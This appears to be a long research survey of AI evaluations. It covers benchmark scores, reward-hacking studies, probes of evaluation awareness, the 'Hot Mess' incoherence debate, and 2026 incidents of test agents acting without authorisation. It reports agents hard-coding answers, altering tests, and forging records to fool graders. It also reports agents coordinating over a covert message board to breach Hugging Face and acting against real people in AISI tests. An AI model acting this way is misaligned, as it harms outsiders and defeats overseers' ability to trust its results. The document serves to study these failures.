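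ARC Prize similarly considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter a test of what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but does not claim it has reached human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The phrase makes the change sound more sudden than it was, since Opus 5 had already reached 30.16% in July, about six weeks before Astra.

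### Results since September and the role of size

Other companies soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November, it added 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list doesn't specify the harness for each score, but its figure of 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the November scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. They do show that models from more than one company can score high, and they leave almost no room to measure further progress on this test.

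Scores on the interactive puzzles vary widely among Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 5.5, from its line of smaller, cheaper models, scored 2.82% in October. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had scored 72.44% a week earlier, and Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% in November. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles, the same models scored 61.3%, 83.9% and 93.8%. Haiku therefore fell much further behind when it had to explore a game and remember what it found.

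This pattern is compatible with a size threshold but is weak evidence for one. Anthropic does not publish the models' sizes, and the models may differ in training too. The scoring also widens the gap, because a model that fails an early level gets no credit for anything after it.

Neither test isolates the effect of model size. AISI compared Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview at the same token budget, so the extra steps most likely came from a better model, though the all-or-nothing count makes the improvement look more sudden. On ARC-AGI-3, both the model and the harness made a large difference. Isolating the effect of size would require testing several models of different sizes from one family, with the same memory and token budget.

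## Whether larger models cheat on tests or recognise them more often

Two behaviours can distort a comparison between a small and a large model, even if both get the same memory and token budget. An agent may pass a test without doing the task, which is called reward hacking, or it may act differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. If either behaviour becomes more common as models grow, a trend in scores partly reflects how agents respond to being tested.

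### Training on a test program with loopholes

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) ran an experiment on language models similar to the one Pan and colleagues had run on small networks with flawed rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models by reinforcement learning to solve programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests a solution passed, but the test program was incomplete and had three loopholes. One let a solution pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The researchers checked whether solutions were right using a complete set of tests that was not used in training. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones.

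They also measured whether a model represents the grader, meaning that it can tell what the test program will accept as well as what the task requires. They showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solves the problem, whether a limited test program would accept it, and whether there is a specific way it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded each answer from 0 to 5. The score is the share of solutions for which all three answers got at least 4.

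| Parameters | Score for representing the grader | Hack rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern. The large rise is between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but they tested no model between those sizes. They also planned to test a 32-billion-parameter model but report no result for it. The rise from 7 to 14 billion is harder to interpret because the 7-billion-parameter score, 0.62, matches the one they give for the base model of that size, which was not trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version scored 0.74, close to the 0.78 of the 14-billion-parameter model, which was also instruction-trained.

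The apparent threshold also depends on how long training lasts. The 14-billion-parameter model began hacking persistently in at least a quarter of its solutions at about step 164, so it would have looked much more honest if training had stopped at step 150. A small model might also start hacking after more training, because it has to find a loophole by chance before the reward can reinforce exploiting it.

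The three questions seem to test more than whether a model can read code. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 0.15 to 0.77 during training and predicted its later behaviour. Among versions of the model saved while it was hacking in under 5% of solutions, those with low scores were still hacking in about 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores had reached 37%.

### Visible and hidden tests

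*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents without training them further. The agents had to write 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked that the features worked together, which the written specification also required. The "reward hacking gap" is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

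Nearly all the models scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gaps between their visible and hidden scores were smaller, but none reached zero. Zhao and colleagues sometimes call the weaker models "smaller", but they ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, and the models come from several developers. The result therefore concerns general capability more than size.

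In the most blatant case, an agent produced a C compiler that only looked up stored answers. The agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The scaffold contributed to the cheating, because its search program selected the table over the real compiler based on the visible test scores.

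Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. The 65-point gap came from poor design, not an attempt to game the tests. A model that programs better will have a smaller gap even if it is just as likely to cheat.

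Longer searches can make the problem worse even when the model stays the same. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, agents repeatedly revised code for graphics processors. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a real improvement by 26.4 percentage points. After 100 steps, the gap was 57.8 points.

### Copied answers and altered tests

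In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) used a stricter definition of cheating. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held most of the tests, with the expected answers. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded answers or changed the tests to make them easier to pass. They classed partial solutions that happened to pass many tests separately, as "heuristic solutions".

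Gabor and colleagues tested ten models in the same scaffold and found no significant trend in hacking rates over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, however, the rate fell as the models became newer and more capable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked far more than any other model on clearly specified problems, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not hack at all. In Anthropic's own tests, which use different tasks, the rate also fell, from 14% for Sonnet 4 to 1% for Sonnet 4.5.

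Agents cheated much more often when the tests were unfair. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers four times, compared with once on the other 145. Nine problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the difference suggests that cheating depends partly on whether an honest solution can pass.

### How all three results can be right

The training study measured what models learn when cheating earns a reward. A larger model is better at finding the loophole, and reinforcement learning then makes it use the loophole more often. The other two studies tested finished models that developers had trained on other tasks with other rewards. A model can therefore quickly learn a hack when trained with a faulty grader, yet seldom hack on an ordinary coding job.

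Studies define cheating differently enough that the definition alone can change the results. In EvilGenie, an automatic judge classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as reward hacking, and counting heuristic solutions as well raised the figure to 25.3%. SpecBench's gap is a broader measure still because it includes honest mistakes, so it can shrink as models become more competent even if the number of deliberate exploits stays the same.

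Greater competence can also lower the rate of deliberate cheating on a fixed set of problems. Suppose an older agent gets stuck on 50% of the problems and cheats on 4% of those, so it cheats on 2% of all problems. A newer agent gets stuck on 10% and cheats on 10% of those, or 1% of all problems. Its measured rate is half as high, although it is 2.5 times as likely to cheat when it gets stuck. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may have stopped cheating only on problems that became easy for them.

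Developers may also have trained models not to cheat. This would explain why the decline appears at one company and not across the industry, but none of the three studies tested this. The training study shows how such training could work and where it might fail. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its score for representing the grader stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the faulty tests, the model reached a 25% hack rate again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

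### What a linear probe measures

Researchers often study evaluation awareness by examining the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text at each layer. To build a linear probe, they feed the model examples of testing and of ordinary use, average the numbers for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far the prompt's numbers lie along that direction.

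If a model represented each prompt with only two numbers, testing prompts might average (3, 1) and ordinary prompts (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the probe would rank prompts by the first number and ignore the second.

Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy as AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high value shows that a simple formula can extract the distinction from the model's activity, but not that the model uses the distinction.

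### A power law that leaves out Qwen

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) developed this test on a single model with 70 billion parameters in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied it to 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how far the AUROC of each model's best-performing layer was from 0.5. They concluded that this distance grows with model size as a power law, and that one could therefore forecast the awareness of future models.

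The paper leaves Qwen 2.5 out of its main analysis, citing unusual patterns and reports that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. The appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the trend. Outside Qwen, the paper names only ten models, and just one has more than 27 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 was also an outlier. Choosing the best layer may also favour large models slightly, because they have more layers and so more chances of a high value by luck.

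In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the test on the same 400 labelled prompts with more model sizes per family. The third column below gives the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column shows how often models were right when asked directly whether a prompt came from a test.

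| Model | Best probe AUROC | Position of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
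| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |

Qwen's values go up and down with size and Gemma's fall, so neither family follows a rising power law. Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised these prompts. They could not complete the prompts from the opening words, and the prompts were slightly less predictable to them than similar ones. This weakens the case for leaving Qwen out, though the models may still have been trained on text about AI testing in general.

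In both families, the best layer is late in the network in small models and earlier in the largest ones. A third family, Llama 3.2, did not show this shift, but Manek tested only two small sizes. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a general property of the prompt.

In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe seems to have separated the prompts by vocabulary alone, which is weak evidence that the model recognised a test. The position 0.02 corresponds to the first of the model's 48 layers, and Manek recorded the numbers entering each layer, so these were taken before the network had combined information from different words.

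### Instruction tuning compared with size

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, could classify chat transcripts as tests or ordinary use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

Performance rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, as much as making a model roughly 5 to 270 times larger. Training models to reason before answering made no reliable difference.

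Even these modest scores partly reflected how well the models recognised the format of benchmark questions, which often look different from chat messages, for example because they offer multiple-choice answers. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had mostly been recognising the format.

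The strongest closed models may be better at recognising tests, especially from agent transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which nine frontier models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Agent tests may be easier to spot because they often contain artificial companies, files or tools. These results come from different companies' releases, so they are weak evidence about the effect of model size.

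### Why detecting a test is not the same as acting on it

*EvalDetectBench* distinguishes a model's capability to detect a test from its propensity to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. It measures only the capability, because methods for measuring the propensity are at an early stage. Probes are even weaker evidence of how an agent will act, since they measure information inside the network that may never affect its output.

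Different measures of evaluation awareness often give conflicting results. In Manek's experiment, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best probe result in its family but did slightly worse than guessing when asked directly. Nayan and colleagues found no significant correlation across models between probe results and the ability to classify transcripts. Only one of the 15 correlations they calculated among six measures was significant.

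The same disagreement appears from prompt to prompt within a single model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open models and had another model judge whether the models' answers showed awareness of a test. The probes had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness. The correlation between probe score and judgement was below 0.19 at every layer, and for four of the six models, a random direction correlated with the judgements at least as well as the probe did.

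Heidari and colleagues also tried steering, which adds activity along the probe's direction while the model writes. Steering a model towards "evaluation" made it mention being tested more often, so the direction can influence output. But the added activity could be as large as the model's normal activity, and some models produced empty answers. The result doesn't show that the much smaller natural differences between prompts have the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen's planning experiments give stronger evidence that a model's natural activity affects its output, because they switched off features that were already active.

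Models do sometimes change their behaviour when told explicitly about their situation. In tests by Nayan and colleagues, 35 models complied with an average of 18.0% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The second drop would not be expected if models behaved well only for graders. One model, Qwen2-7B, complied 30 percentage points more often when told that the situation was hypothetical.

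None of these experiments followed an agent through a long task. To show that an agent acts on signs that it is being tested, researchers would need two versions of a task that offer the same tools and opportunities and differ only in whether those signs are present. They could then compare the agent's behaviour in the two versions, and repeat the comparison with models of different sizes from the same family.

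### Effects on measured trends

Reward hacking can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Progress looks faster when evaluators count successful cheating as success, as in the highest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. It can look slower on SpecBench, where weak and strong models score almost the same on the visible tests, so a chart of those scores would hide the stronger models' real advantage.

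Evaluation awareness matters most for trends in misconduct. Suppose an agent takes unauthorised actions in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested, and in 2% when it does. If it recognises 30% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 7.6%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80% of tests, they will measure 3.6%. Misconduct will appear to have halved, even though the two models behave the same in ordinary use.

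Tests can also overestimate misconduct in ordinary use. An agent that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things it would avoid elsewhere, as the vending-machine agents' remarks about simulated harm suggest. The overestimate would grow as agents got better at recognising simulations. Evaluators can't correct the figures without knowing how agents respond to a detected test. Heidari and colleagues mention one outside evaluator who declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because its output so often stated that it was being tested.

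## Whether larger models fail more consistently

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same way each time. If the repair agent from the online-shop example always rounds discounts wrongly, the owner can find the fault once and correct for it, but if it makes a different mistake in every run, the owner has to check every repair. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow and tasks get longer.

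The study tested an idea from one of its co-authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had observed that many fears about AI assume a superintelligent system would also be "supercoherent", meaning it would consistently pursue one goal. He argued that people are the most intelligent animals, yet their behaviour is often inconsistent and self-defeating.

### Bias and variance

Suppose an agent attempts the same task many times. Its error then has two parts:

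error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the agent's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much individual runs scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error. Incoherence is 0 if the agent makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if all its error comes from variation between runs.

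Statisticians usually apply this split to models trained several times. Hägele and colleagues instead apply it to one trained model, varying the random sampling of its output and, on some tests, the example questions in its prompt.

When a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an agent that passes a task in a share p of its runs has a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). These add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. The table applies these formulas to three invented agents. Its last column shows outcome consistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks.

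| Agent | Failure rate | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves one half of the tasks, never the other half | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves every task in half its runs | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Solves every task in 95% of its runs | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The first two agents have the same failure rate, but only the first fails predictably. The third agent is much more dependable than the second, yet its incoherence is almost twice as high. On a single pass/fail task, incoherence equals the success rate p, so an agent that improves evenly on all tasks becomes more incoherent by this definition. Outcome consistency rises over the same change because it counts repeated successes as well as repeated failures.

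### Models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which reason before they answer. Two of the tests were multiple-choice, MMLU and a set of difficult science questions called GPQA. Each model answered every question 30 times. On these two tests, the researchers measured error by comparing probabilities assigned to the options, and different ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

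The agentic test was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks based on real faults in software projects. The agents worked from a command line and had up to 250 messages and one hour per attempt. The researchers ran each model 30 times on all the tasks and applied the pass/fail formulas to each unit test (a small program that checks one part of the code).

The researchers also asked models about topics such as being switched off. Sonnet 4 alternated between two answers to one such question in almost every sample, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

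### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned on average, and found that incoherence rose with reasoning length in every setting they report. On SWE-bench, incoherence also rose with the number of actions. Of the models tested on SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest incoherence on short tasks and the steepest rise.

Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To control for it, the researchers split each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate. Coding runs with more actions than usual for their task were also more incoherent, though their scores differed only slightly. The time and message limits could explain part of the coding result, because a run that reaches a limit counts as having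 changed nothing, and mostly long runs reach one.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer answers would scatter more whichever model wrote them, because a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can be made to support any of them. If this is right, length still helps to predict scattered errors, but it doesn't show that reasoning for longer makes a model less consistent.

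Another result suggests that length is not the cause. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy and, except in Sonnet 4, made its errors slightly less incoherent. A run that is unusually long for its task may mean the model is struggling, whereas a larger budget gives it more chance to correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think better error correction probably explains the benefit, but they could not confirm this because developers don't publish how the budgets work.

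Averaging several answers reduced incoherence more predictably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged up to 32 at a time. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. An agent can seldom use this method for its actions, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

### Easy and hard questions

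The best evidence about size comes from the Qwen3 models. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, using reasoning length as a measure of difficulty because accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, variance fell faster than bias on easy questions, so incoherence fell, but bias fell faster than variance on the hardest questions, so incoherence rose, though the researchers call this last trend noisy.

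Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper repeated the test with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. In Llama 3, incoherence did not rise with model size on the hardest MMLU questions. In Gemma 3, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size in four of the five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest, as RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Size also predicted incoherence less well than reasoning length did. On GPQA, incoherence rose with reasoning length in nearly the same way for every size of Qwen3.

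A simple mechanism could produce both trends. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, and its developer releases one of two possible successors.

| Agent | Tasks always solved | Tasks solved half the time | Tasks never solved | Failure rate | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 20 | 20 | 30% | 17% |
| Successor that masters the half-solved tasks | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| Successor that starts to solve the hardest tasks | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20% | 50% |

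Both successors fail less often than the original, by the same amount. The first successor's remaining failures are all repeatable, as might happen on easy questions. The second sometimes succeeds where the original always failed, as might happen on hard questions. This makes its errors less predictable, even though it has not become worse at anything. The real multiple-choice results are based on a different error measure, so this is only a possible explanation of them.

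### Transformers that imitate an optimiser

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the lowest value of a function. The function was shaped like a long, narrow valley in four dimensions. The optimiser took steps of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction, and the transformers learned from 20,000 of its paths to predict the next step from the current position. In the test, each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

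Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did, so their remaining error was more incoherent. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Incoherence also rose as the paths went on, at every model size. Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones, can't explain this rise, since the transformer saw only its current position, not its past steps.

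The experiment isolates the effect of size well, but it measures something slightly different from the other tests. The transformers always chose their most probable output, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical. The variance must therefore come from the different starting points, whereas in the coding test it comes from repeated attempts at one task. The smallest transformers were also too weak to progress past a certain point, which kept their variance low.

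### The dispute over the word "incoherence"

RobertM mainly objects that the technical definition of incoherence differs from what most people mean by the word. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an incoherence of zero. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand has an incoherence of almost 100%, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM sees no reason to think such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal.

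Sohl-Dickstein replied that he would much prefer the second model. He argued that if it did pursue a goal it was not trained for, the goal would probably differ between runs. He accepted the point about the broken model. In another reply, below RobertM's critique, the research team conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They distinguished this from making few errors and from making similar errors throughout a single run, which people might also mean by coherence.

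An agent affected by self-conditioning might repeat one kind of mistake throughout one run and a different kind in the next. Its errors would be consistent within each run, but the measure would count them as incoherent because they differ between runs.

RobertM also objected that the summaries claimed too much about size, because incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein answered that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the paper's three main settings. But one of these is the imitation of an optimiser, and the other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither measures language models' errors on real tasks. The third setting, Qwen3 on MMLU, gave mixed results.

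The wording has since become more cautious. In its abstract on the conference website, *The Hot Mess of AI* states that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The revised paper applies this only to their failures and uses the term "error-incoherence". In their blog summary, Hägele and colleagues now call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy passages in the summary's first version. The revised abstract still predicts that future AI systems will be more likely to cause industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This prediction extrapolates a long way from experiments with multiple-choice questions, coding tests and transformers with at most 5 million parameters.

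### Different failures with the same variance

A single figure for variance also combines failures that have different causes. In one run, the repair agent might forget an instruction it read hours earlier. In another, it might never open the file that describes a special discount. In a third, it might see two conflicting instructions and follow the wrong one. All three raise the variance if they happen only in some runs, but each needs a different remedy. Researchers could separate them by changing one thing at a time, for example by repeating the forgotten instruction just before the agent acts. Hägele and colleagues did not do this, and they list studying complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings as an open problem.

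Bias also has several causes. An agent can fail the same task every time because it lacks a skill, because the answer key is wrong, or because it pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. RobertM makes this point about the optimiser experiment. The smallest transformers had a large bias there because they could not follow the path, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a different goal.

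*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example of bias from faulty scoring. Mehta ran agents with four models ten times each on 200 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In 52 cases among the hardest questions, an agent took nearly the same actions every time and was marked wrong. About 30% of those answers were right but worded differently from the key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

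Mehta's results are also evidence against the idea that better models generally fail more erratically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the four models, and 61% of its errors came on questions where it acted consistently, compared with 25% for the less accurate Llama 3.1 70B. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of size. Mehta also judges consistency by how similar an agent's actions were, whereas Hägele and colleagues use variance.

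### Predicting what an agent will do

As a model's failure rate falls, its remaining errors can therefore become more or less predictable, and evaluators have to run the same task repeatedly to find out which. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their reliability score includes robustness and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence as well as consistency.

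The kind of error determines which safeguards work. In Mehta's experiment, taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most runs share. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the four models, which reached 87% to 88% accuracy but answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by only about one point under this rule.

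Incoherence is a poor guide to whether a model has a goal of its own. A model can have low incoherence because it lacks a skill or the test is faulty, and a model with a goal can have high incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein argues that deception would show up as bias, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about a result its developers didn't want. This holds only if the model acts on its goal in most of the measured runs. A model that sabotaged one run in fifty and otherwise did the task correctly would have an incoherence of 98%. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test might show no such errors. Even a long and apparently deliberate intrusion into a computer network would count as incoherent if the agent seldom attempted it in other runs.

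Consistent failure is most likely where training rewarded the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues believe none of their tasks had a seriously flawed objective, and they expect bias to dominate in tasks that do. Beigi and colleagues trained models on a faulty test program, and the larger ones learned to exploit its loopholes, which fits this expectation.

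## Unauthorised actions by agents in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within a few weeks, Anthropic, the UK's AISI and Meta each reported that agents in security tests had taken unauthorised actions against outsiders. These agents may have behaved in a new way, or agents may always have tended to cheat on hard tasks and now have enough skill and opportunity to do damage.

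### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (a closed-off virtual computer), without all the safeguards of its public products. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents were told they would fail if they used any other weakness.

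Some agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a service that supplied software to the sandboxes. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They found login details that people had left exposed online, gained control of some of the company's servers and copied private data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

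OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and says that an internal team noticed such activity later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the software service after an outage, and the rebuild happened to erase the messages. Agents set up a new board the day after testing restarted, and another agent, unaware of it, created the main one about five hours later, so the discovery was not a fluke.

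About 95% of the agents in the attack ran one internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as first describing the research model as "even more capable" than Sol. OpenAI later called it "comparable in scale" to Sol, so its greater capability probably did not come mainly from size. Neither OpenAI nor METR says how many agents ran each model in total. If OpenAI launched 19 times as many agents with the research model as with Sol, agents running either model could have been equally likely to join the attack.

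### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

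Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, while METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not included this check in its version of the test, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

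METR based this conclusion partly on 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive for about 30%. These figures are rough, because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to classify the motives and had little time to check the results. The motives also overlapped, since 97 of the 100 agents showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records. But both motives are forms of reward hacking, so the agents were cheating whichever mattered more.

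Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to take part. Others kept to some limits while breaking larger ones. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset from a hacked account, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. METR searched all of its approximately 1,300 agent records for agents that considered alerting a human. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted anyone.

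In at least 96 of the records, agents had deliberately created false entries to make it look as if a command had done something it had not. The cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scoring program. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, though it warns that its search could have missed better-hidden attempts.

### How one discovery spread to hundreds of agents

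The message board let agents do things together that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time. One agent that was running low on budget passed its notes to another with a larger budget. The second agent then divided the work among hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. But agents also ignored one another's requests, duplicated work and followed false theories about why their sandboxes kept restarting.

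When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and over 90% of them joined in. When participation is this high, a rare act by one agent can change what hundreds do. For example, one agent in 10,000 might find a way to contact the others, and most of them might then join in.

| Agents running at the same time | Chance that at least one finds a way to communicate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
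| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

Coordination among hundreds of agents is the most novel part of the Hugging Face incident, but it could have appeared suddenly because OpenAI ran so many agents at once. A tester who runs 100 of these agents will almost always see them work alone, but will almost always see a large group form when running 50,000 with the same model.

OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication became more frequent as the run went on. Attempts to probe the test's infrastructure also became more frequent, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI believes that the communication began as a by-product of exercises in which it had allowed agents to work together. This is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning can increase such behaviour without any increase in model size. Agents that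 used more reasoning effort also found the message board more often, which suggests that test-time compute is another cause.

### Real people as targets in AISI's test

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. The agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run, and Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine runs.

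| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
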